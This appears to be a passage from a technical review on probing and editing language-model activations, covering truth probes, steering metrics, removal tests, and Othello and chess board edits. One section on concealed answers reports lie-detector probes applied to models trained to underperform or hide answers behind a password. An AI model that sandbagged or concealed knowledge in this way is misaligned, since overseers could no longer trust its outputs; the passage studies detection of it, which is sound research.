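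In a controlled task with exact labels, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that models answered unreliably even though the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid answers above invalid ones well. This ranking scored 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The answers were unreliable because the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was off by 4.6 standard deviations, and fitting one number corrected it. Across 90 prompt configurations of five models, the quality of the answers depended strongly on how far off the cut-off was, while the ranking barely changed.

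A misplaced cut-off between "true" and "false" could explain part of the probe's lead on BoolQ and CREAK, but it can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. The two studies also tested different abilities. Checking answers in a controlled task may be easier for an 8-billion-parameter model than recalling a little-known record label, so the small gain on the first task doesn't rule out a larger gain on the second.

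### Unlucky samples

Sampling many answers to the same question shows whether an error was bad luck. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little when most of the answers were correct. The gain reached 30 to 40 points in some groups where the model did not tend to give the correct answer, such as when one wrong answer dominated or many different answers competed. Part of the gain follows from how they formed the groups, because a majority vote is almost certain to fail when one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. Random choice is therefore the fairer baseline.

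Gekhman and colleagues found errors that luck can't plausibly explain. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% when they also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the correct answer's probability was below 1%. An answer with a 0.3% chance per attempt would fail to appear in 1,000 attempts only about 5% of the time.

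This limits how much a developer can gain by sampling more answers. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

The probe accepted correct answers that the model almost never generates, so it had not simply learned to recognise likely answers. But it may have learned another shortcut from the wording of its training examples. The correct examples came from the model's most likely outputs and the incorrect ones from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder wording. The correct answers that the model rarely generates came from a database with clean wording, which may have helped the probe accept them. A classifier given only the text of each answer could test this.

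### Concealed answers

A confident disagreement between a model's answer and its probe doesn't establish that the model is hiding what it knows, and Liu and colleagues use the word "deception" without claiming that their models intend to mislead. A better test separately varies whether the model is under pressure to hide a fact and whether it knows that fact. If the probe tracks knowledge, its reading should stay the same when the model is told to lie but disappear when training removes the fact.

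*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presents a model with a question and candidate answers, then reads from the model's activations which answer it recognises as correct. Across eight models from five families, the method recovered the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions the models could not answer and 0.25 for chance. Recognition was 0.85 to 0.93 when models concealed their answers, including models that Dingeto had trained to underperform and models that require a password before they answer properly. When unlearning (training that removes particular knowledge) had deleted the fact, recognition fell to the level for questions the models could not answer.

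The unlearning result is useful because a probe that relied on how plausible the candidates sound would probably have kept working. But unlearning can also disturb activations in other ways, so the test needs control questions that the unlearning was not meant to affect.

### Correlates of truth

A probe trained on true and false answers may learn a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data. Researchers can test for this with examples that lack the correlation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gave models personas that assert falsehoods. Most of the earlier probes it tested had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 in the original comparison, but many dropped sharply when the true and false responses shared a persona, and some fell below chance. The results suggest that truth had been confounded with compliance, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether a response followed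 the model's instructions. The failures also occurred in the newer Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and were often worse there than in Llama.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that ten surface features of the answers matched or beat the probes on new tasks, and that labels from heuristic rules created an apparent signal that passed the usual transfer checks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and included statements that were neither true nor false. Two-category probes often confidently classified these as true or false, while probes trained with more categories did better.

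If a probe reads a general representation of truth, it should also work on tasks outside its training data. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes often beat chance on other datasets but rarely beat the model's output probabilities. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found little similarity between probes trained on different tasks. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in more capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on short question answering. Transfer may therefore depend on the model and on how similar the tasks are.

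Control tasks with random labels show what a probe can memorise, but not whether the real labels correlate with something else the probe could be using. Comparing models can help detect this. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicts whether one model will answer a question correctly, using that model's activations and, separately, those of other models. If a probe on another model does equally well, both probes may have learned only which questions are hard, and their success is no evidence of knowledge private to the first model.

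### Predicting and steering events in stories

Even a probe that predicts better than the available text may not provide a direction for changing the model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured prediction, advantage over the text, and steering separately. They generated 500 stories with each of four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. A language model then identified 23,355 events in the stories and labelled whether each one changed a character's inner state, a social relationship or the outside world.

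At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of later events. They were scored by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks the true cases near the top. For the next event, the probes scored 0.754 on Gemma and 0.701 on OLMo, compared with about 0.47 for a constant guess on either model. Probes on all four models scored above baseline for at least the next four events.

But the story so far also gives clues about what comes next, so Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on a separate embedding model's representations of that text. The probe on activations outperformed both main text-based predictors only for the next event, by 0.081 on Gemma and 0.090 on OLMo. For later events, the probe's success is not clear evidence that the activations contain more than a good reader could infer from the text.

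To steer the stories, the researchers added or subtracted the probe's direction for social events at one layer during every generation step, then had the language model label the events in the new stories. With OLMo, adding 16 standard deviations raised the average share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting the same amount lowered it by 24.4. The changes were larger at 32 standard deviations, but 7 of the 100 stories generated with the direction added contained no events. Steering also changed the shares of the other event types.

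The same method failed on Gemma, although Gemma's probe had predicted events better than OLMo's. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, pushes of 8 standard deviations in either direction lowered the share of social events. The labelling model classed 22 stories as degenerated with the positive push and 29 with the negative push. A different layer or size of push might work better, so the failure doesn't show that Gemma doesn't use the information. In OLMo, the push acted throughout each story, so the result shows that the direction can change the mix of events, but not that the activations at the end of one event determine the next.

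## How to score an edit in probe space and in observation space

In a simulated environment, a researcher can compute what a successful edit should produce by making the same edit in the simulator. For example, the researcher can move the ball, advance the simulator one step, and compare the model's frame with the simulator's. Brodjian and colleagues used this comparison to test editability. Jung and colleagues, who steered stories, had to ask a language model whether the stories contained more social events.

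### The edit test

The test has five steps:

1. Run the frozen model on a held-out sequence and save its latent state z at one layer, along with its unedited prediction ô of the next observation.
2. Choose a target state s\* by changing one variable of the true state s. For example, move one disc but keep its velocity and the other disc as they were.
3. Advance the simulator one step from s and one step from s\*. This gives two reference observations, o for the unedited world and o\* for the edited world.
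4. Use an editor to turn s\* into a new latent state z\*, and write it into the model in place of z.
5. Run the remaining layers to get the edited prediction ô\*, and compare it with both references.

Brodjian and colleagues ran 1,000 such cases for each environment. They skipped edits that would hardly change the next observation, because no output could show whether those edits had worked. They also fitted their editors only on ordinary pairs of latent state and simulator state, never on the outputs that the edits should produce. An editor trained on those outputs could find activations that produce them, but this would reveal little about how the model encodes the state.

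The edit changes only the last position in the sequence, and later layers can still attend to the unedited activations at earlier positions. An edit can therefore fail even when the new latent state is good.

### Three editors

*Pseudoinverse injection* uses a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b, and moves the latent state by

z\* = z + αW⁺(s\* − f(z)).

The bracket is the difference between the target and the probe's current reading, W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix W, and α is the step size. With α = 1, this is the smallest change to the (standardized) activations that gives the requested reading. We can check the reading by putting z\* back into the probe:

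f(z\*) = Wz + b + WW⁺(s\* − f(z)) = f(z) + s\* − f(z) = s\*.

The second step uses WW⁺ = I, which holds whenever the rows of W are linearly independent. The result doesn't depend on the model's later layers, so it would be the same even if those layers ignored z. It would also hold if W contained random numbers, as long as its rows were linearly independent. The probe's reading after a full step therefore confirms only that the researcher did the arithmetic correctly.

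*Gradient steering* uses a probe with a hidden layer, which has no simple inverse. It repeats the update

z ← z − η∇L(f(z), s\*),

where L is the probe's loss for the target state, the gradient is with respect to z, and η is the step size. Brodjian and colleagues take 100 steps and give the variables that should stay the same a fifth of the normal weight in the loss. They write the result at one layer and repeat the procedure at later layers. The updates directly reduce the probe's loss, so a good reading from that probe shows that the optimization worked, not that the model's output changed.

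The third editor, the *inverse map*, involves no probe. It is a neural network g fitted to predict the latent state from the simulator's state, and it overwrites the activations with

z\* = g(s\*).

Because g minimizes squared error, it approximates the average latent state of all training examples in state s\*. The overwrite discards any other information in the old latent state, such as details of the history that s\* doesn't determine, which can damage the output if later layers use that information.

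### Probe Skill, Edit Index and Edit Fidelity

Brodjian and colleagues use one score for decodability and two for editability. The first is the skill score introduced earlier for board squares:

Probe Skill = 1 − L_probe / L_trivial,

where L_probe is the probe's held-out error and L_trivial is the error of always guessing the mean or the most common category. For numerical variables with squared error, it equals held-out R², and like R² it has a maximum of 1 and no lower limit.

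The Edit Index measures whether the edited prediction is closer to the edited world or to the unedited one:

Edit Index = (d_unedited − d_edited) / (d_unedited + d_edited).

Here d_edited is the root-mean-square distance between ô\* and o\*, and d_unedited is the distance between ô\* and o. Both distances are computed over only the part of the observation that differs between the two worlds, such as the pixels that a moved disc leaves or enters. The index runs from −1, when that part of ô\* matches the unedited world, to +1, when it matches the edited one.

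Edit Fidelity covers the whole output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − RMSE(ô\*, o\*) / RMSE(ô, o\*).

The score is 1 if the edited prediction is perfect and 0 if it is only as good as the prediction without an edit. It is negative if the edit made the prediction worse, and it has no lower limit.

An example shows why both scores are necessary. Suppose a frame has 100 pixels, an edit should change four of them from 0 to 1, and the model's unedited prediction is perfect.

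| Edited prediction | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before the edit | −1 | 0 |
| Exact average of the two worlds | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four pixels correct, the other 96 each wrong by 0.3 | +1 | −0.47 |
| Correct everywhere | +1 | 1 |

Judged by Edit Fidelity alone, the edit in the second row would look like a considerable success, but the frame shows a half-bright disc in both places. A model trained with squared error may well produce such a frame, because when two worlds are both plausible, the average of their frames minimizes the expected error. In the third row, the Edit Index is perfect, but the edit has ruined the rest of the frame.

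Brodjian and colleagues count an edit method as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25. An Edit Index of +0.4 means that the changed part of the prediction is 2.3 times as close to the edited world as to the unedited one. An Edit Fidelity of 0.25 means that the error over the whole output has fallen by a quarter. These thresholds are conventions, so the scores are more informative than a count of successful methods.

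Researchers usually try many layers and step sizes and report the best combination, which favours an editor with more settings to try. Choosing the settings on one set of edits and scoring them on another avoids this bias. When Brodjian and colleagues did so, they chose the same settings in 87% of cases, and no score changed by more than 0.1.

### An edit that succeeds only in probe space

The smallest example of a misleading probe has two activations. Suppose both equal the state plus independent noise, with a variance of 0.01 in the first and 0.09 in the second. The best linear estimate of the state weights each activation in proportion to one over its noise variance, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A linear probe with enough data would learn almost exactly these weights, even though the model's output copies only the second activation.

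The state is 2, the noise happens to be zero, and a researcher wants to change the state to 5. The pseudoinverse of the probe's weights is (0.9, 0.1)/0.82, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A full step therefore adds 3 × 0.9/0.82 = 3.29 to the first activation and 3 × 0.1/0.82 = 0.37 to the second.

| Edit | Activations | Probe's reading | Output | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
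| None | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Pseudoinverse, α = 1 | 5.29 and 2.37 | 5 | 2.37 | −0.76 | 0.12 |
| Pseudoinverse, α = 8.2 | 29 and 5 | 26.6 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| Write 5 to both | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | +1 | 1 |

With the full step, the probe reads 5 but the output moves only from 2 to 2.37. The output is now 0.37 from the old value and 2.63 from the new one, so the Edit Index is (0.37 − 2.63)/3 = −0.76 and the Edit Fidelity is 1 − 2.63/3 = 0.12. Gradient steering through the same linear probe would end at the same point, since its gradient also lies along the probe's weight vector.

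The third row has the opposite mismatch. A step 8.2 times as large produces the right output, but the probe's reading is far off. Anyone who tried enough step sizes would find this one and might conclude that the probe's direction controls the state. In a larger model, other parts of the output would probably depend on the first activation, so setting it to 29 would damage them and lower Edit Fidelity. The output in this example has no other parts, so the score does not fall.

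The researcher could have noticed a problem from the activations alone. On real inputs, the two activations differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of √0.10 = 0.32. After the full step they differ by 2.93, more than nine standard deviations. No input would plausibly produce this pair, so the model's behaviour on it is poor evidence of how the model normally works.

### Decoding weights and encoding patterns

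The probe's weights describe how to estimate the state from the activations, but to make an edit, we need to know how the activations change when the state changes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain this difference for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). In their example, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a cognitive function originates. A sensor can have a large weight in a decoder without recording any signal from that function, because the decoder may use it to cancel noise in other sensors.

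*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example in which one measurement is the target minus some noise and another is the noise alone. The best decoder adds the two, with a weight of 1 on each, and predicts the target perfectly, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the target. If these were activations in a model, a pseudoinverse edit would put half of the change into the activation that contains only noise.

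The correction converts decoding weights into an encoding pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* gives it as

A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the measurements, W contains the decoder's weights (one column for each target variable), and Σₛ is the covariance of the target variables. In the example with two activations, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 but both entries of A are about 1, because both activations rise by 1 when the state rises by 1. Moving along this pattern adds 3 to each activation, which writes 5 to both and produces the right output. The inverse map would do the same, since the average activations for a state of 5 are 5 and 5.

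A researcher can also find the encoding pattern directly by regressing the activations on the state. For a variable with two values, this gives the difference between the average activations for each value, a common steering direction in language models. Steering along an encoding pattern can still fail. In Rayworld, the world of moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues reached an Edit Index of only −0.02 this way. A pattern is the same direction everywhere, so if the activations follow a curve as a disc moves across the frame, it can't take them from one position to a distant one. A nonlinear inverse map can follow the curve.

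### Removing information

Steering tests whether a new value in the activations leads to a matching output, but removing the information tests whether the output depends on it at all. The best-known removal test is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced for the language experiments mentioned earlier. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researcher deletes a property's directions round by round, as Jain and Wu did for position, until linear classifiers do no better than guessing the most common class. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the remaining activations and compares the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

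The example with two activations shows why the deletion must be repeated. Deleting the first probe's direction still leaves 88% of the state's value in the activation that the output copies. If the state has a variance of 1, a second probe can predict it from the remaining activations with an R² of 0.90. Deleting the second probe's direction as well removes what is left, so the output no longer varies with the state. Repeated deletion would therefore show that the output depends on these activations, even though a full step along the first probe's direction hardly changed the output.

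A removal test can also miss information necessary for a model's task. Rozanova and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs whose correct label depends on exactly two features. One is the relation between a term in the first sentence and the term that replaces it in the second, such as "dog" and the more general "animal". The other is whether the context preserves truth when a term becomes more general. ("Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply "no animals bark".) For one RoBERTa model, removing the relation between the terms cut the probe's accuracy from 81% to 40%. The model's own accuracy stayed at 80%, and removing both features barely changed it.

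Rozanova and colleagues then removed the label itself, which the model's final classifier has to predict. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, although it fell by 16.5 in another version of the model. They attribute the weak effects to the procedure deleting only a few directions from a large representation. Deleting the same number of random directions consistently had no effect either, so the usual control could not help. The final classifier may also have used nonlinear traces that linear probes missed. In either case, an unchanged output is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

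Rozanova and colleagues' alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. The researcher adds the directions back one round at a time and tracks how quickly the model's accuracy recovers. They found that this matched the known structure of the task better and distinguished more clearly between models.

### Independent probes

The output may stay the same after an edit because the editor failed to change the variable's representation, or it may change because the editor altered something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) check for both problems with validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit.

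Their first measure, completeness, is 1 minus the total variation distance between the validation probe's prediction after the edit and the intended result. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When the edit replaces one value with another, the intended result puts all the probability on the new value. When it removes a property, the intended result gives every value equal probability, and they rescale the distance so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1.

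Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the properties it should leave alone. For each such property, it equals 1 − d/d_max, where d is the distance between the probe's predictions before and after the edit, and d_max is the largest possible distance. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else, the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real task and on a control task.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S), so an editor that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity.

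Canby and colleagues edited the language model BERT as it filled in the verb of sentences such as "the boy with the keys \_\_\_ the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("keys"). The table gives results for the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
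|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations to the other value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes linear directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the smallest sufficient set of linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear classifiers, so the large gap between them comes from how each method changes the activations. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has no natural target. The noun "boy" has a plural, "boys", but no form without number, and the validation probes were never trained on activations from a sentence with such a form. The low completeness of removal may therefore partly reflect using the probes outside their training data. Among the other methods, gradient methods were the most reliable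 in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

More reliable edits generally had larger effects on the output. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep lowered this by almost 100 points at most settings, so the verbs followed the edited number. But a validation probe cannot replace a check of the output. In the example with two activations, a second probe trained on fresh data would learn the same weights, 0.9 and 0.1, because they are the best for any data from that network. It would also read 5 after the edit, while the output remained at 2.37. Training the second probe independently guards against an edit that exploits one probe's quirks, but it doesn't test whether later layers use the direction that all good probes share.

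Completeness also can't distinguish between editors that all reach its maximum, so any difference in their reliability comes from selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its method on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M.

### Reference conditions

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what other, simpler changes to the activations would achieve. Four comparisons are especially useful:

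- *No edit.* Edit Fidelity is zero here by definition, but the Edit Index is usually a little above −1 because the model's predictions aren't perfect. In the experiments of Brodjian and colleagues, it was between −0.98 and −0.89 for the main variants. An inverse map also needs a second version of this check, in which the researcher writes g(s) for the unchanged state. If that disrupts the output, the overwrite itself is harmful, whatever the target.
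- *A random direction.* A push of the same size in a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from general disturbance. As Rozanova and colleagues found, random directions may do nothing in a large representation, which makes this control easy to beat. Jain and Wu's deletion of directions with matched variance was a harder test.
- *A wrong target.* The researcher edits a different object or asks for a different value, then scores the output against the original target. If the score stays high, the effect isn't specific to the request.
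- *Activations from a real example.* The researcher runs the model on the full history of the edited world and copies its latent state into the original run at the same layer. This shows what a realistic latent state can achieve at that point. If it fails, the later layers may be relying on earlier positions, and the editor is probably not to blame.

In Rayworld, copied activations reached an Edit Index of +0.91 and the inverse map reached +0.59, so a better editor could improve on the inverse map. This comparison can't be made when no history leads to the target. In standard Othello, for instance, more than half of the boards that Brodjian and colleagues requested by flipping one token could not arise in any legal game.

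They also compared the inverse map with a lookup that averages the latent states of the ten training examples nearest to the target. An inverse map that had only memorized its training data should do no better than this lookup. The actual inverse map did better in every version of Rayworld.

### When the output is hard to measure

Even in a simple environment, the score can depend on how the researcher reads the output. Brodjian and colleagues trained one version of their disc model to assign probabilities to 421 possible frames. The inverse map had an Edit Index of +0.65 when only the exactly correct frame counted, and +0.84 when they averaged the predicted frames and compared the average with the correct frame. The first method gives no credit for a disc that is one pixel off, while the second gives partial credit for a blur.

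An open-ended prompt has no correct output to compare the edited text with. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) chose topics that are easy to detect, such as coffee, chess and snow, and steered four language models towards them on 210 open-ended prompts. It measured how often the text referred to the topic and, separately, how coherent the text was, much as the Edit Index and Edit Fidelity separate the requested change from the quality of the whole output. It also measured the probability of words related to the topic, which can reveal an effect that random sampling hides.

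Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score coherence and compared its scores with those of human raters and a grammar checker. Without the coherence score, a model that repeated "coffee" endlessly would have looked like a success. They compared editors by the normalized distance between the original and edited activations, because a step size of 10 can change the activations by different amounts in different methods. Edits to activations often made the text less coherent and did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

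For video, a researcher can run a detector on the generated frames, but the detector's errors then become part of the score. *FORCE* (Sood and Lee, 2026) avoids this by scoring predicted states. Its model observes four objects in a box, infers which pairs are joined by springs, and predicts how the objects will move. An edit removes a spring, changes a spring's length, copies a length from another pair, or adds a spring. A decoder can draw the predicted scene, but Sood and Lee use it only for illustrations. Scoring the frames would require a decoder that keeps track of each object over a long sequence and a measure that separates the effect of the edit from drawing errors.

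They also score the change that an edit causes, not the final positions:

Δŷ = ŷ_edited − ŷ_unedited, and Δy\* = y\*_edited − y\*_unedited,

where ŷ is the model's prediction and y\* is the simulator's result. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, averaged over the objects that the edit should move, with a zero wherever the model's prediction doesn't change. They made this choice because the model's ordinary prediction error was 1.5 to 11 times as large as the true effect of an edit. At the upper end of that range, the Edit Index would stay within about 0.05 of zero even if the edit changed the prediction by exactly the right amount, because the prediction would be far from both worlds.

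On held-out videos, the four kinds of edit scored between 0.19 and 0.37, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 for a version of the model trained and tested on exact positions. Editing the wrong pair of objects scored close to zero. But for changes to a spring's length, a rule that pushed the two objects in the expected direction scored 0.29 on the development videos, compared with 0.37 for the model, so most of that score required no learned dynamics.

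Predicted states are stronger evidence than a probe's reading after a pseudoinverse step. The model updates the predicted positions itself, so removing a spring can affect them only through the forces it predicts. But Sood and Lee built the form of the simulator's forces and its update rule into the model, so their result doesn't show that a model without this structure would respond correctly, or that the frames would be right.

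The cosine also ignores the size of a change, because it measures only direction. In the example with two activations, the output moved by 0.37 when it should have moved by 3. Both changes are positive, so the cosine is 1, even though the Edit Index is −0.76. Reporting the ratio of the actual change to the intended one, 0.12 in this case, would reveal the failure.

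## Editing the board in Othello and chess models

The best-known edits that succeed in both probe space and observation space come from board-game models. Most of this research is on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*.

Othello begins with four pieces in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Each new piece must trap at least one opposing piece in a straight line between itself and another piece of its own colour. The trapped pieces change colour, so a single move can change squares far from the one played. Othello-GPT receives only the list of squares played so far and predicts the next one. Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board.

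The Othello model's most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions. The researchers also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the result.

### Legal moves on the edited board

In each test, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one piece in the model's activations and worked out the N legal moves on the edited board. They compared these with the model's N most likely moves and added up the false positives and false negatives. If four moves are legal and the model's top four include only three of them, the score is two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. Errors always come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of cases contained any error.

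Li and colleagues first needed a probe that could decode the board before they could edit it. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had high error rates, 20–23% across the layers, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7% on the trained network and never got below 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly, and edited it by gradient steering through the nonlinear probes.

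The test set had 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable boards. Without an edit, the model's moves averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The unreachable boards are the more demanding test because the model can't have learned their legal moves from examples of those boards.

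This score doesn't measure how much probability each move receives, so a newly legal move can count as correct even if the model gives it less probability than the other legal moves. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the model's probabilities with an equal split among the legal moves, and found a similar trend.

### Relabelling the pieces

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they used black and white labels. They used the same trained model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe with black and white labels and 98.7% for a nonlinear one.

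To see why the labels matter, suppose an activation s is +1 when a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The piece's colour is then s × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. As in the exclusive-or example, a linear probe can't recover this product from s and t, but a probe with a hidden layer can, which probably explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

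The size of the original error fits this explanation. About 47% of squares in the data were occupied, so a probe that perfectly distinguished occupied squares from empty ones but guessed colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes of Li and colleagues did only slightly better, with a lowest error of 20.4%. On the skill score described earlier, the best probe still gets a respectable 1 − 20.4/47 = 0.57, even though it may have detected little more than which squares were occupied.

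A model that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" can also use the same rules on every turn, because swapping the colour of every piece turns black's legal moves into white's. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend to only one player's moves.

A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong description of the state. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. Whether this representation is linear depends on whether the researcher probes for distance or its square. The world coordinates in Jain and Wu's velocity labels may have caused a similar problem.

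A successful relabelling needs a test beyond probe accuracy, because trying many descriptions makes it more likely that one will fit by chance or through a correlation. Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by editing the model's activations. To change a piece from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, without any gradient steps. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reported near-perfect edits with directions from linear probes.

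| Edit | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a piece's colour, reachable board | Gradient through a nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a piece's colour, unreachable board | Gradient through a nonlinear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a piece's colour | Add a linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a piece | Add a linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
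| Undo a colour change from the latest move | Subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the others from Nanda and colleagues. The simple addition worked as well as gradient steering, which supports the new labels.

In the last row, the researchers used a separate probe to detect whether the latest move had flipped a square. The probe detected flips very well, with an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100. But subtracting its direction left more errors than the other edits did, possibly because the activations still contained the piece's new colour along the "mine" and "yours" directions.

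### Edits that later layers undo

A successful edit of Othello-GPT usually has to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a piece on C4 at the fifth layer, and the probe read the new colour there but the old colour again at the next layer. They repeated the edit at each later layer, and eventually the new colour persisted without further correction.

Later layers can still draw on unedited activations, which contain evidence for the old board. Nanda and colleagues also found that the output changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest the same explanation, but add that the model may repair its computation after damage, as other language models sometimes do.

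The starting layer also matters. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing the last five of the eight layers. Starting earlier worked less well, and they suggest this is because the first layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, so the edit would look like a complete success if judged by the probe alone. But the model's moves did not match the new board, presumably because too few layers remained to work out the new legal moves.

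Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed that a linear representation of the opponent's pieces causally influences Othello-GPT's decisions. They found that the representation and its causal role depend on the layer and on the model's complexity. We expect a shallow model to be harder to edit, like the deepest layers of a larger one, because it has little computation left once a probe can read the board.

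### Removing pieces in a chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested similar edits on a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million online chess games. Their linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of the twelve kinds of piece, and were right on up to 95% of squares. The labels used absolute colours, which had failed in Othello. Absolute colours may work in chess because a piece never changes sides.

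In the main test, Davis and colleagues removed the piece on the square the model was about to name, such as a bishop it was going to move, by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece. They then measured how much of the model's next-token probability went to moves that were legal without that piece. By this measure, edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time.

Edits based on sparse autoencoders succeeded only 41% of the time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept. This one had 12,288 features, with about 14 active at a time. Probes based on these features also read the board less accurately, reaching at most 88%. In the first six layers, they did about as well as a linear probe on the model's input embeddings. The edits may therefore have worked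 less well because the autoencoder lost information about the board or made it harder to read.

The 88% figure is also weaker evidence of an editable board than the Othello results. In chess, removing one of a player's own pieces leaves most of the other pieces' moves legal, so an edit that only stopped the model from naming the removed piece's square would score well. Suppressing moves is less likely to be enough in Othello, because changing a piece's colour often makes new moves legal as well as making old ones illegal.

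One example from the same study is more convincing. After white's pawn moved to e4 and black's to d5, the model assigned 75.8% probability to capturing the black pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited four squares to put black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, so that the e5 pawn blocked white's e4 pawn. The model then assigned 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn, although the edit had not changed e4.

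The chess results also suggest that reading the board and editing it work best at different layers. In their preprint, Davis and colleagues report that probe accuracy peaks in later layers, while edits work best in earlier ones. They conclude that probe accuracy can't be used to predict whether an edit will succeed. The introduction to the published article omits this conclusion, but the Othello results agree with it.

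Very weak edits had little or no effect on the chess model, and very strong ones made it output nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits should get exponentially weaker as the game gets longer to keep the output valid.

For an edit to work the same way in every game, the model should have similar activations whenever the same position arises. Davis and colleagues found that activations were more similar between move sequences leading to the same position than between other sequences. The difference in cosine similarity grew from 0.04 in the embeddings to 0.70 in the last layer. However, sequences that lead to the same position often contain many of the same moves in a different order, which may explain some of the similarity. A comparison with sequences that share as many moves but lead to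 different positions would separate the effect of shared moves from that of the shared position.

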